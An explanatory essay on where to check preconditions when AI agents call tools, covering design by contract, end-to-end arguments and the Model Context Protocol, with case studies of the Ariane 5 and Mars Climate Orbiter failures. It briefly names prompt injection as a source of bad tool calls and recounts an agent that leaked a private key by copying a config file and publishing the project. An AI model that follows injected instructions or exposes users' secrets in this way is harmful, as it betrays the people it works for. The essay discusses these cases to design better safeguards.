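# Precondition checks where AI agents call tools

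## Tool calls, preconditions and where a check can sit

A tool call is a language model's request for another program to do something, such as generate an image, run code, or query a database or a second model. The orchestrator is the language model that decides which tool to call next and with what arguments. Because it can only produce text, it needs an ordinary program, called the harness, to send it requests, carry out its calls and return the results. People usually call the orchestrator, harness and tools together an AI agent. Agents are now used in software engineering, finance and health care.

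A tool call may be malformed, name a file that does not exist, or arrive at the wrong moment. Some part of the system has to catch such calls, or the failure carries over into whatever the agent does next. Long before language models, programmers had to decide which part should do this whenever one piece of software called another. They arrived at several incompatible answers, mostly assuming that the caller was also a program.

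### One call from start to finish

Suppose an assistant has a tool with the signature edit_image(image_id, mask_id, prompt, size), which repaints part of a stored picture. The image_id identifies the picture, and the mask_id identifies a mask, another image of the same dimensions that marks the region to repaint. The prompt describes what should appear there, and size sets the dimensions of the output. This is a generation tool, which means it produces new content and there is no single correct output. A user has uploaded a photograph of a living room, an earlier call has produced a mask of the sofa, and the user asks to replace the sofa with a green armchair.

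The harness first assembles the model's context, the text that the model reads. Besides the conversation, the context describes every available tool: its name, an explanation of what it does, and a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments' names, types and allowed values. The model then writes a call, typically a few lines of JSON (a common text format for structured data) with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness parses that text and sends the call to the tool. When the tool returns a result, the harness adds it to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user instead of another call. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, stress that the model never calls a tool directly. A deterministic interpreter in the client program makes every call, so ordinary code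 can always intervene.

The tool boundary is the point where the call passes to the tool and the result comes back. The image tool receives four values and has no access to the conversation behind them, and the model learns about the outcome only from what the tool returns. If the image store is down and the tool reports an error, the failure is signalled and the model can react. If the tool returns a picture of the right size with the sofa still in it, the failure is unsignalled. The result has the expected form, so unless something inspects the picture, the next step uses it as though the edit had worked.

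### Five kinds of precondition

A precondition is something that must be true before a call if the tool is to work as specified. The image tool has quite different kinds of preconditions, which require different information to check.

| Kind | In the example | Can a schema express it? | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | size is an allowed value | Yes | The call itself |
| Existence | image_id refers to a real image | Only the pattern of the identifier | The image store |
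| State | Mask and image have equal dimensions | No | Both files, as they are at the time of the call |
| Authority | This user may edit this image | No | The user's identity and permissions |
| Intent | The prompt says what the user asked for | No | The conversation, and sometimes the user |

A schema describes the text of a call, so it can check the call's form well but little else. It can require image_id to be a string that matches a certain pattern, but "img_4821" matches whether or not the store holds such an image. A harness can rewrite the schema before each turn so that image_id accepts only the IDs of images in the current conversation. The schema then also checks that the image exists, as long as the list stays accurate. The image's state is harder to check in advance, since another process may crop the photograph after the harness has measured it.

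Intent differs from the other four because it is, strictly speaking, a precondition of the larger job that the user gave the whole system. The edit_image tool can work exactly as specified on a prompt that the user never meant, so no check inside the tool can establish intent.

### What caller and tool owe each other

The usual notation for such conditions is the Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

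{P} C {Q}

P is the precondition, C is a piece of program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the image tool one could write:

- P: size is an allowed value; image_id and mask_id refer to stored images; the two have equal dimensions; the user may edit the image.
- C: result = edit_image(image_id, mask_id, prompt, size)
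- Q: result refers to a new image of the requested size; outside the mask it matches the original, apart from scaling; inside the mask it shows what the prompt describes.

When P is false, the triple guarantees nothing about the outcome. The call could crash or return a good picture of the wrong room. The last clause of Q is unlike anything in the contract of, say, a sorting routine, because no exact test exists for whether a patch of pixels shows a green armchair.

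Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned this logic into a working method called design by contract. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) presented it as a set of guidelines for reliability, by which he meant correctness and robustness together. The preconditions and postconditions of a component form its contract. The caller, or client, must make P true and may then count on Q, while the component, or supplier, may count on P and must make Q true. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* uses the example of an airline. The passenger must pay, arrive on time and bring only acceptable baggage, and the airline must then fly the passenger to Chicago. It owes nothing to someone who turns up late or has not paid. The caller is at fault if P is false at the moment of the call, and the supplier is at fault if P is true but Q turns out false.

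### Three classical answers

Design by contract requires a precondition to be stated explicitly once, with one party responsible for checking it. That party is the client, so "a routine body should never test for the precondition", according to Eiffel Software, the company behind the Eiffel language. Gotshalks (2009), in lecture slides on the method, says a second test makes programs larger, slower and more complex, adds sources of error, and blurs who is responsible for what. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, an article about the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, hold that an engineer who has proved a condition impossible may leave out the check entirely. The method still allows testing at run time. In Eiffel, the precondition is part of the routine's declaration, and a compiler option can turn on automatic tests of every such clause, during development or in the running product.

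Under the opposite policy, defensive programming, every routine checks its input, whatever the stated preconditions. In Hoare's notation, this replaces {P} C {Q} with {true} C {Q or an error report}. The supplier has to do more work, even when the caller is careful, but the policy works when the supplier doesn't know who is calling, as is usual for a service on a network.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, ask which layer of a system is able to check at all. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return bad data, a program may garble a buffer, the processor may make a transient error, the network may drop or alter packets, and either machine may crash midway. The network can protect data in transit with checksums (short codes computed from the data, which almost always change if the data does), but that deals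 with only one of these five threats. So the file transfer program has to read the copy back from B's disk, compute its checksum, compare it with the original's and start again if they differ. Once it does that, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries. They concede that this can matter a great deal, because on a lossy network the expected time to transfer a whole file grows exponentially with its length.

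"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a network at MIT where programmers relied on a partial check. A checksum protected each packet as it travelled between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside them, and one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and the owners of the damaged files had to compare them by hand with old listings.

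For the image tool, the end-to-end argument puts the decisive check with the user, who knows which sofa had to be removed. A schema check in the middle is like the packet checksum in that it takes little effort and is worth having, but doesn't show that the job is done. The file transfer had two advantages that many tool calls lack. A checksum settles whether a copy is right, but there is no comparable test for a generated picture. The program could also repeat a failed copy, whereas a sent email cannot be recalled. When an action is irreversible, a check on the outcome comes too late, and the end-to-end argument gives no reason to skip the check beforehand. Saltzer and colleagues called their principle a guideline, not an absolute rule, in a passage that *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* (Witchel, 2025) reproduces for students. They also warned that the end points must be identified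 carefully. A later review, *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* (Moors), adds trust as a criterion for choosing between a local check and an end-to-end one.

### A caller whose behaviour no code fixes

A language model is hard to trust to meet preconditions, which is a problem for design by contract most of all. Under that method, a false precondition is a bug. Once a programmer fixes it, the program meets its obligation on every later run, and a check can be left out only when there is proof of this. Nobody can prove it for a model, because the model's output depends on its trained weights and whatever text is in its context. A better prompt or further training makes bad calls rarer but does not rule them out. Adam and colleagues list two causes of wrong arguments, confusion and prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that the model reads), and their threat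 model treats the language model as untrusted.

The contract can still hold if "the caller" means the model and harness together. Harness code can then test P before dispatch, so the pair meets the caller's obligation however erratic the model's output is. The old objection that double checking adds computation is also much weaker here, since looking up an identifier takes very little compared with running an image model. The objection that it adds sources of error still holds. If the harness and tool each keep their own copy of the rule on allowed sizes, sooner or later someone will update only one of them.

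### Where a check can sit

The earliest possible check is the orchestrator's own judgement, but nothing enforces it. If a tool description mentions that the mask and image must match, a capable model will often look up the dimensions or ask the user. The model can also see the conversation, so it is well placed to catch a prompt that departs from the request.

With constrained output, the software that runs the model can exclude every next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema as the model generates a call. This guarantees that the call is well formed, but not that its values are right. It can even hide an error. If the model was about to write an image size that the tool does not support, the constraint makes it write a supported size instead. Any validator would have caught the unsupported size, but now the tool produces an image of the wrong size.

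The next place for a check is the harness, before the call is dispatched, where ordinary code can consult things outside the call, such as the image store, the user's permissions or a budget. *CamAgent* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for analysing wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Each tool declares its preconditions next to its schema, and the model drafts a plan of calls. A local program then tests names, arguments, dependencies, privacy constraints, call budgets and preconditions before anything runs. The program can reject a call but cannot rewrite the plan, so the model still decides what to do. The system got through six test questions without a failed tool call, which is encouraging but does not show how much the checks contributed. Any check of this kind also needs a rule for when it cannot finish, for instance because the permission service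 does not respond. The harness can then either block the call, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open.

The tool can also check preconditions, and it is often the best place to check state because it reads the data at the moment of use. One CamAgent tool estimates how much of an area a species occupies. It fits its statistical model only if the records document when each camera was operating, and otherwise returns an error that explains what is missing. If it computed a plausible number without that information, nothing would signal the failure.

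After a tool runs, the harness can check the postcondition by inspecting the result before the model reads it. For example, it can confirm that an image file opens and has the requested size or, with more effort, have a second model judge the content. This check can keep an error from spreading, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

The remaining option is capability restriction, which removes the need for a check by withholding the tool or permission that a violation would require. For example, an assistant without a delete function cannot delete anything. It is hard to withhold the right amount. Adam and colleagues point out that a file-writing tool should be able to write to a project folder but not to the user's shell configuration, and that the path is often known only when the call arrives. They therefore propose small sandboxes inside each tool, with a policy that the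 client sends along with the call. In their best example of the difficulty, a user asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which becomes public. They observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each of the two calls, taken alone, could pass every check on form, existence, state and authority. A fixed policy could prevent the leak only with a blanket ban, such as no network access, which users would soon switch off.

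### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents now reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It specifies the messages between a client, which is part of the harness, and the servers that host tools. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by two of MCP's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports that its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. It also announces the revision of 28 July 2026, which is still current in December 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

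Every MCP tool has an input schema and may have an output schema. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that tool authors may now use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including those that combine alternatives or make one rule depend on another. An input schema can therefore require either a mask_id or a verbal description of the region. It still cannot require that two stored images have equal dimensions, and a tool definition has no separate field for such a condition. The tool's author can state the condition in the prose description, where the model may or may not act on it, or enforce it in the tool's code.

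Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls. It strongly recommends, but does not require, that clients validate results before the model receives them, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, and set time limits. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return results that conform to it, and the protocol recommends that the client verify this. This is defensive programming, since the supplier, here the server, has the binding duty to check inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also recommends failing closed on one small point. If a schema refers to an external document that the software cannot fetch, it advises rejecting the schema rather than treating it as permissive.

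The Model Context Protocol (MCP) distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover unknown tools and malformed requests, and the client may withhold them from the model. Tool execution errors are returned as ordinary results with the flag isError set to true, and the client should pass them on. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an MCP proposal, moved failed input validation into the second group. It describes a flight-booking tool whose schema can check the format of a departure date but not whether the date is in the future. When users gave only a day and a month, the coding assistant Cursor typically filled in the year 2024, and it sent the same call three times because the explanation of the error never reached the model. The proposal predicts that the change will raise completion rates, but it includes no figures. Documentation for the MCP software kit gives an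 example of the resulting behaviour. A weather tool accepts state codes of at most two characters, so a call with "California" fails before the tool author's code runs, and the model sees a message that the string is too long. Meyer's method would count that call as a defect for a programmer to fix, whereas MCP treats the error as feedback for the model's next attempt.

The July revision also removed sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection to track which picture or shopping basket a conversation is about. Instead, it returns a handle, an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model has to copy into later calls. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that this works better than hidden state, because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. But a copying error, even of one character, could make the handle refer to nothing or to someone else's basket. The specification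 recommends, without requiring it, that servers return an explicit error for an unknown or expired handle, so that the model can create a new one, and that servers that authenticate their callers check on every call whether the caller may use the handle.

MCP provides for checking intent only by asking the user. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Adam and colleagues question how much such prompts achieve, because people tire of them and approving a shell command is a check only if the person understands what the command will do.

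## Ariane 5: an unchecked number in a reused component

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software, reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, had calculated a number too large for the space reserved for it. Bertrand Meyer used the accident as evidence for his method, design by contract. An engineer of flight control software disputed that evidence point by point. Their main disagreement was over how much a written precondition achieves by itself.

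### From one number to the break-up

Ariane 5 measured its movements and its attitude (the direction it pointed) with an inertial reference system, known by its French initials as the SRI. An SRI had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, which sent angles and velocities over a data bus to the rocket's main computer. The main computer steered by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it if the active one failed.

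The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the following sequence, in which H0 is the time of the main engine ignition command.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| H0 − 3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode. The function that aligns them before launch stays on for another 50 seconds. |
| About H0 + 7 s | The rocket lifts off. The alignment function no longer serves any purpose. |
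| H0 + 36.7 s | In the backup SRI, a value called the horizontal bias exceeds the range of a 16-bit integer. The conversion raises an exception, and the unit shuts down. |
| About 0.05 s later | The active SRI fails for the same reason and transmits a diagnostic bit pattern. |
| Shortly afterwards | The main computer processes the pattern as flight data. It swivels the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's, to their extreme positions. |
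| H0 + 39 s | The rocket meets the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The boosters separate from the main stage, which triggers self-destruction. |

The horizontal bias indicates how precise the alignment is, and it depends on the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. When the value did not fit, the conversion raised an exception, which interrupts the normal run of a program. The specification required the SRI to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data bus, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor. The main computer could not switch to the backup SRI because it had stopped one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier.

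Investigators recovered both SRIs and read their memories. Engineers also ran the SRI software in a simulation with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed the same way. The inquiry board considered this chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers had examined every operation that might raise an exception, including such conversions, and had found seven variables at risk. To keep the SRI computer's workload within its 80% maximum target, they protected only four of them. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this, but the source code did not mention the justification.

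The assumption was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the horizontal bias below the limit with an adequate margin during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerates faster at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as quickly. Jézéquel and Meyer therefore consider the original analysis correct for Ariane 4. The inquiry board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. By the board's account, even for Ariane 4 nobody had the proof that design by contract requires before an engineer leaves out a check.

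The alignment function kept running because of an old requirement. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and at five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two points, keeping the alignment running allowed a quick restart without a normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

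Tests could have exposed the problem, but the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers simulated complete flights many times, but with software models in place of the real SRIs. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it regarded them as already fully qualified. There were also technical obstacles, including a simulation that ran in steps of 6 milliseconds while the SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond. The inquiry board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in relying on the SRIs' separate qualification and earlier use on Ariane 4.

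### The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed

For Jézéquel and Meyer, the unacceptable part was that a reusable module had no precise specification. They write that the requirement for the horizontal bias to fit into 16 bits stood in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, the routine would have begun like this:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
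    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
    do
        ...
    ensure
        ...
    end
```

DOUBLE is a floating-point type. The line after "require" is the precondition, and "ensure" introduces the postcondition, which the example leaves unspecified. Anyone who wanted to reuse the routine would have found the limit in its declaration and in the documentation that Eiffel tools generate from it.

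Jézéquel and Meyer saw three ways this line might have prevented the accident. Developers could have switched on automatic checks of all preconditions during testing. They could also have left the checks on in flight, although limits on computing time would probably have ruled that out. Jézéquel and Meyer thought the line would have helped most in review, because a competent quality assurance team would have checked whether every call satisfied every precondition and so discovered that the Ariane 5 software did not meet the Ariane 4 routine's requirement. They answered "probably yes" to the question of whether the method would have avoided the crash.

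### Garlington's critique

Ken Garlington had worked on flight control software since 1984, including software for the F-16 and F-22 fighter aircraft. He argued in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) that the method would have been neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket.

Garlington began with the precondition itself. In the web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, the argument has the type INTEGER, so the conversion would have failed before the precondition applied. The printed version avoids this fault by using DOUBLE. Neither version sets a lower bound, although a value below −32,768 would have caused the same failure. The right value for Maximum_bias also depends on whether the routine scales the number before storing it. Another web version, *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), gives the limit as 2^16, which applies to unsigned integers and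 is twice the correct limit. These are small slips in a two-page article, but they support Garlington's warning that a programmer who makes a mistake in a routine can also make one in its precondition.

Garlington's objections to the review argument are more serious. The draft he circulated that July (Garlington, 1997) lists what had to happen for a review to catch the error. Someone had to write the condition into the code correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise and the relevant information about Ariane 5 then had to read the code, not just other documents, and pick out this condition from all the others. The developers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the condition down. If they had recorded every improbable condition, the list would have been much longer and the reviewers more likely to overlook the one that mattered.

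The requirement for information about Ariane 5 is the hardest to avoid. A reviewer cannot tell from the code whether the horizontal bias will stay below Maximum_bias. That requires a calculation based partly on the rocket's trajectory. The partners had deliberately left the trajectory data out of the SRI's specification, so the SRI's supplier didn't have them. The prime contractor, which was responsible for the whole rocket, could more easily have obtained the data, but it had taken part in the decision to leave them out.

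Automatic checks during testing would have had the same problem, because Ariane 4 data would always have satisfied the precondition. A test with Ariane 5 data and the real SRI would have revealed the fault even without a precondition, because a complete shutdown would have been obvious. The inquiry board also concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure.

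On checks during flight, Garlington's main objection was that Jézéquel and Meyer did not discuss what the software should do when a check fails. A real-time system often cannot stop or ask a human operator, and he had found it very difficult to write suitable responses for such systems. On Flight 501, for example, the SRI raised an exception when the conversion failed, and its specification required a shutdown after any exception. A violated precondition in Eiffel also raises an exception, so under the same specification an Eiffel check would have shut down both units a moment earlier.

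### Stating, checking and responding

Jézéquel answered on a web page that also collected other contributions to the debate. One was by Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, who thought almost any additional care in this area would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel conceded that design by contract is, strictly speaking, neither sufficient nor necessary, but he considered it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new context. He also replied to the objection that reviewers may not read code. He argued that preconditions are located in the code but belong to the component's specification, and that tools can extract them for people who read only documents.

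Meyer conceded less, maintaining in an August 1997 newsgroup post that reliable software requires contracts and adding that no one had ever called them sufficient. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, replied that "probably yes" means contracts are sufficient.

Garlington is right that the article claims too much. A precondition in the code would not have supplied the missing trajectory data or a safe response to the exception. But he undervalues what a written limit can do before anyone runs a test. The inquiry board noted that the SRI's specification did not list the restrictions that came from how the unit was built. It thought such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have helped reveal the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. This supports Jézéquel and Meyer on the need to state the limit, but not on the need to state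 it in Eiffel. Whether someone who knew the trajectory saw the limit mattered more than where it was written.

The dispute is easier to settle if one separates three tasks that the word "contract" tends to run together:

- **Stating the condition** means writing down that the horizontal bias must fit into 16 bits. The SRI's developers could do this, because they had chosen the format.
- **Checking the condition** means finding out whether it holds in the new setting. Before the flight this required the Ariane 5 trajectory, and during the flight it required a test in the software.
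- **Responding to a violation** means choosing what happens next. This required knowledge of what the value was for and what the rest of the rocket would do without the SRI.

On flight 501, the software correctly detected that the number was too large, but its response was wrong because the Ariane programme had designed the error handling for random hardware failures. If one unit develops a random fault, it makes sense to shut it down and use the other. But a design error affects both units, because they run the same software, and here it disabled two healthy computers within a twentieth of a second. Nothing depended on the horizontal bias after lift-off, so the software could have discarded the value and carried on.

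*Ariane 501* (1996), a statement by the European Space Agency (ESA), lists corrective measures that address all three tasks. The people responsible for the whole rocket were to be told how equipment behaves, both normally and when it fails, and the people working on the equipment were to be told how it would be used in flight. Engineers were to simulate real trajectories on the SRI's electronics. A fault was no longer to shut down the processor. ESA also decided to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, which removes the need to check this conversion in flight.

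### A diagnostic pattern processed as flight data

The rocket broke up because of a second failure, at the interface between the SRI and the main computer. The main computer kept running after the exception. It treated the diagnostic pattern from the active SRI as a measurement, calculated that the rocket had turned off course, and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had never occurred. Jézéquel and Meyer omit this failure and say that the exception crashed the onboard computers, which ended the mission.

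The SRI signalled its failure, but the failure became unsignalled at the main computer, which used the diagnostic information in its flight control calculations as if it were attitude data. The steering program required its input to describe the rocket's attitude, but nothing enforced this precondition. The main computer could have tested for a marker that separates diagnostics from measurements. It could also have compared each new attitude with the previous one, since a large rocket cannot turn very far in 72 milliseconds.

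Such a test in the main computer could have kept the nozzles from swinging violently, but it probably would not have saved the flight. With both SRIs down, the computer had no other source of guidance, and an SRI cannot restart in flight because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate. The inquiry board considered the loss of the mission inevitable from that point.

The board therefore recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimates. This would have worked on flight 501, where the gyroscopes and accelerometers were working and only an unneeded calculation had failed. Garlington pointed out that the board did not specify how a unit should produce such estimates, and his earlier draft warned that the recommendation could hide the random hardware faults that the shutdown rule was meant to catch. A unit with a broken gyroscope might then keep sending plausible angles,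 and the main computer would steer by them unless the unit also marked them as unreliable.

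## Mars Climate Orbiter: well-formed data in the wrong unit

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and relay signals for the Mars Polar Lander. On 23 September 1999, it fired its engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and never resumed contact. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a program on the ground that wrote thruster data in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software expected newton seconds. The software on Ariane 5 had detected a number that it could not store, but the orbiter's numbers fitted their fields and no program rejected them.

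### From the thrusters to the trajectory

Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the orbiter, ran it from Denver, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. Sunlight pressing on the solar panels also turned the orbiter slightly, and the wheels had to absorb that momentum. Before the wheels reached their limit, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. Each of these "angular momentum desaturations" also pushed the whole spacecraft slightly, and the navigators had to include that push in their calculations.

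After a desaturation, the orbiter sent data about it to Earth. Lockheed Martin's SM_FORCES ("small forces") program processed the data and wrote the results to a file, which JPL's navigators used to calculate the change in velocity. An interface specification set the file's format and its unit, the newton second. In design by contract terms, the unit was part of SM_FORCES's postcondition and of the navigation software's precondition. SM_FORCES broke this contract by writing the results in the wrong unit. The spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation correctly, in metric units.

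### One entry in the file

*Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the same kind of file for an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. In one line of its sample data, thruster 1 fires 31 pulses of 0.1 seconds each, with "IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000". The impulse bit is the impulse of one pulse, or force multiplied by time, so the thruster delivered 31 × 0.44 = 13.64 newton seconds in total. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a program that made the Mars Climate Orbiter mistake would have written the same impulse bit in pound-force seconds, as 0.44 ÷ 4.45, or about 0.0989. Navigation software that read this value as newton seconds would have calculated a total of 3.07 newton seconds and left 78% of the impulse out of the trajectory.

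The altered line looks normal in both format and size. The specification reserves eight characters for the impulse bit, five of them after the decimal point, and both 0.09892 and 0.44000 fit. The altered value implies an average force of 0.99 newtons for thruster 1, close to the 0.88 newtons of the smaller thrusters in the same sample file, which deliver 0.264 newton seconds in 0.3 seconds. A range check loose enough for both kinds of thruster would therefore have accepted it. To flag the value, a program would have needed the rated force of thruster 1, about 4.4 newtons.

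The unit appears in Ekelund's description of the field but not in the file itself. Under the heading for failure protection and detection, the document has only the word "None". A tool's schema can have the same gap if it declares an argument as a number and mentions the unit only in the prose description. Even a check of physical dimensions would have missed the orbiter's error, because a pound-force second and a newton second both measure impulse.

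### How the error accumulated

A small mistake in velocity becomes a large mistake in position if the spacecraft coasts for long enough. If one ignores gravity and later corrections, the position error on arrival is roughly

error ≈ Σ δvᵢ × (T − tᵢ)

where δvᵢ is the part of the velocity change that the navigators missed at desaturation i, tᵢ is the time of that desaturation and T is the time of arrival. Suppose that the push in the sample line had acted in a single direction on the orbiter, which weighed 629 kilograms at launch. The missing 10.57 newton seconds would have come to 1.7 centimetres per second. Over 100 days, that adds up to about 145 kilometres.

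The orbiter also desaturated its wheels 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. They were used to Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical. The orbiter had a single array on one side, so sunlight turned it much more strongly. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect. Engineers later decided the flip was unnecessary and removed it, but nobody told the navigators.

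Tracking from Earth would normally expose such an error. The navigators measured the Doppler shift of the orbiter's radio signal, which shows motion towards or away from Earth but not sideways. Most of the thrust during a desaturation was perpendicular to that line of sight, so they saw only a small part of its effect. This thrust was also perpendicular to the flight path, so the orbiter was on course to pass closer to Mars than they calculated.

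On 15 September the orbiter carried out its fourth and last planned trajectory correction. NASA's board gives these altitudes for the first closest approach to Mars:

| Source of the figure | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Target of the fourth correction | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates in the following week | 150–170 km |
| Lowest estimate about an hour before the engine burn | 110 km |
| Minimum that the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
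| Reconstruction after the loss, with the unit corrected | 57 km |

The radio signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted. The orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

### What the navigators noticed

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and wrong attitude data. Instead, Lockheed Martin e-mailed them when a desaturation was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. In April 1999 they began using the corrected files, and within a week they could see that the files understated the effect of the desaturations.

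So the unit error left evidence five months before the orbiter reached Mars. The navigators analyzed the mismatch further, but they did not know the attitude control system well enough to explain it. As the orbiter approached Mars, they also compared paths calculated from Doppler data, from range data (the measured distance) and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet, and nobody resolved this discrepancy either.

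The navigators discussed the problem by e-mail without filing a report in JPL's formal anomaly system, which would have required someone to follow it up. The board found that they had not conveyed their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to project management, and that the spacecraft team had not understood them. The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* puts more of the blame on managers. It says they would not respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course", but gives no source for the phrase. If this account is right, the managers should not have required proof, since an unexplained discrepancy was already a reason to keep further away from the planet.

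A fifth correction, discussed in the final hours, could have raised the orbiter's path shortly before the burn. But the team had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the commands already on board left no time to send it and verify the result. A change of orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the Mars Polar Lander, due to land on 3 December. The project therefore failed open, going ahead with the burn while the discrepancy was still unexplained.

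On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity data. The unit error was discovered two days later. This is strong evidence that the two teams could have found it in April if they had examined the file together.

### Checks that would have caught it

The easiest remedy is to put the unit into the data. If the line had ended in "0.09892 LBF-S", the navigation software could have converted the value or rejected the file. Programmers can also make the unit part of a value's type, so that a function that takes newton seconds rejects a bare number or a value in another unit. Both methods work only if someone attaches the right unit where the number originates, in this case the manufacturer's data on thruster performance. A programmer who mistakes those figures for metric will label them as newton seconds, and the label will make the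 error harder to suspect.

An end-to-end test could have caught the error without relying on unit labels. Engineers could have taken a firing with a known effect, passed its data through SM_FORCES and the navigation software, and compared the calculated change in velocity with the known one. A result too small by a factor of 4.45 would have been obvious. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had run such a test. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the board added that verification of the individual module and later of the navigation algorithms both missed the error, despite evidence of an anomaly. The known effect has to come from an independent source, because a test that takes its expected values from SM_FORCES would repeat the mistake and pass.

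During the flight, the orbiter routinely calculated the velocity change from each desaturation in the correct unit and transmitted it to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with the ground file would have been more direct, because the two would have differed every time by a factor of 4.45, which engineers would have recognised as the number of newtons in a pound-force. Comparing two calculations of the same quantity can catch errors that nobody anticipated, provided that the calculations do not share the faulty part. Language models face the same problem as the navigators when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, and experimenters have since created this situation deliberately.

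### The board's contributing causes

The board named the wrong unit as the only root cause. NASA's rules define a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that someone could have controlled systematically, so the term refers to its place in the sequence and does not make it the most important cause. The board also listed eight contributing causes:

1. Nobody detected the faulty modelling of the spacecraft's velocity changes.
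2. The navigation team was unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not perform the fifth trajectory correction.
4. Systems engineering did not manage the transition from development to operations adequately.
5. Communication between parts of the project was inadequate.
6. The navigation team had too few people.
7. Training was inadequate.
8. Verification and validation did not deal adequately with the ground software.

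Several of these explain why the navigators saw a discrepancy for months but did not find its source. A different team had handled navigation during development. The operations team joined shortly before launch, had attended none of the main design reviews and had not helped test the ground software. It was flying three missions at once, and in the period before the orbiter reached Mars, only the team lead and one navigator worked on it. The operations project also had no mission assurance manager, whose duties could have included checking the file against its specification.

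According to NASA's second report, a lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems was "at the heart" of the navigation failure. The report also links the original error to training, because the developers of the thruster software were inexperienced and had no specialists to guide them. Their inexperience and lack of guidance explain the error better than one programmer's carelessness. A specification protects an interface only if developers use it and somebody tests the result, and neither happened on this project.

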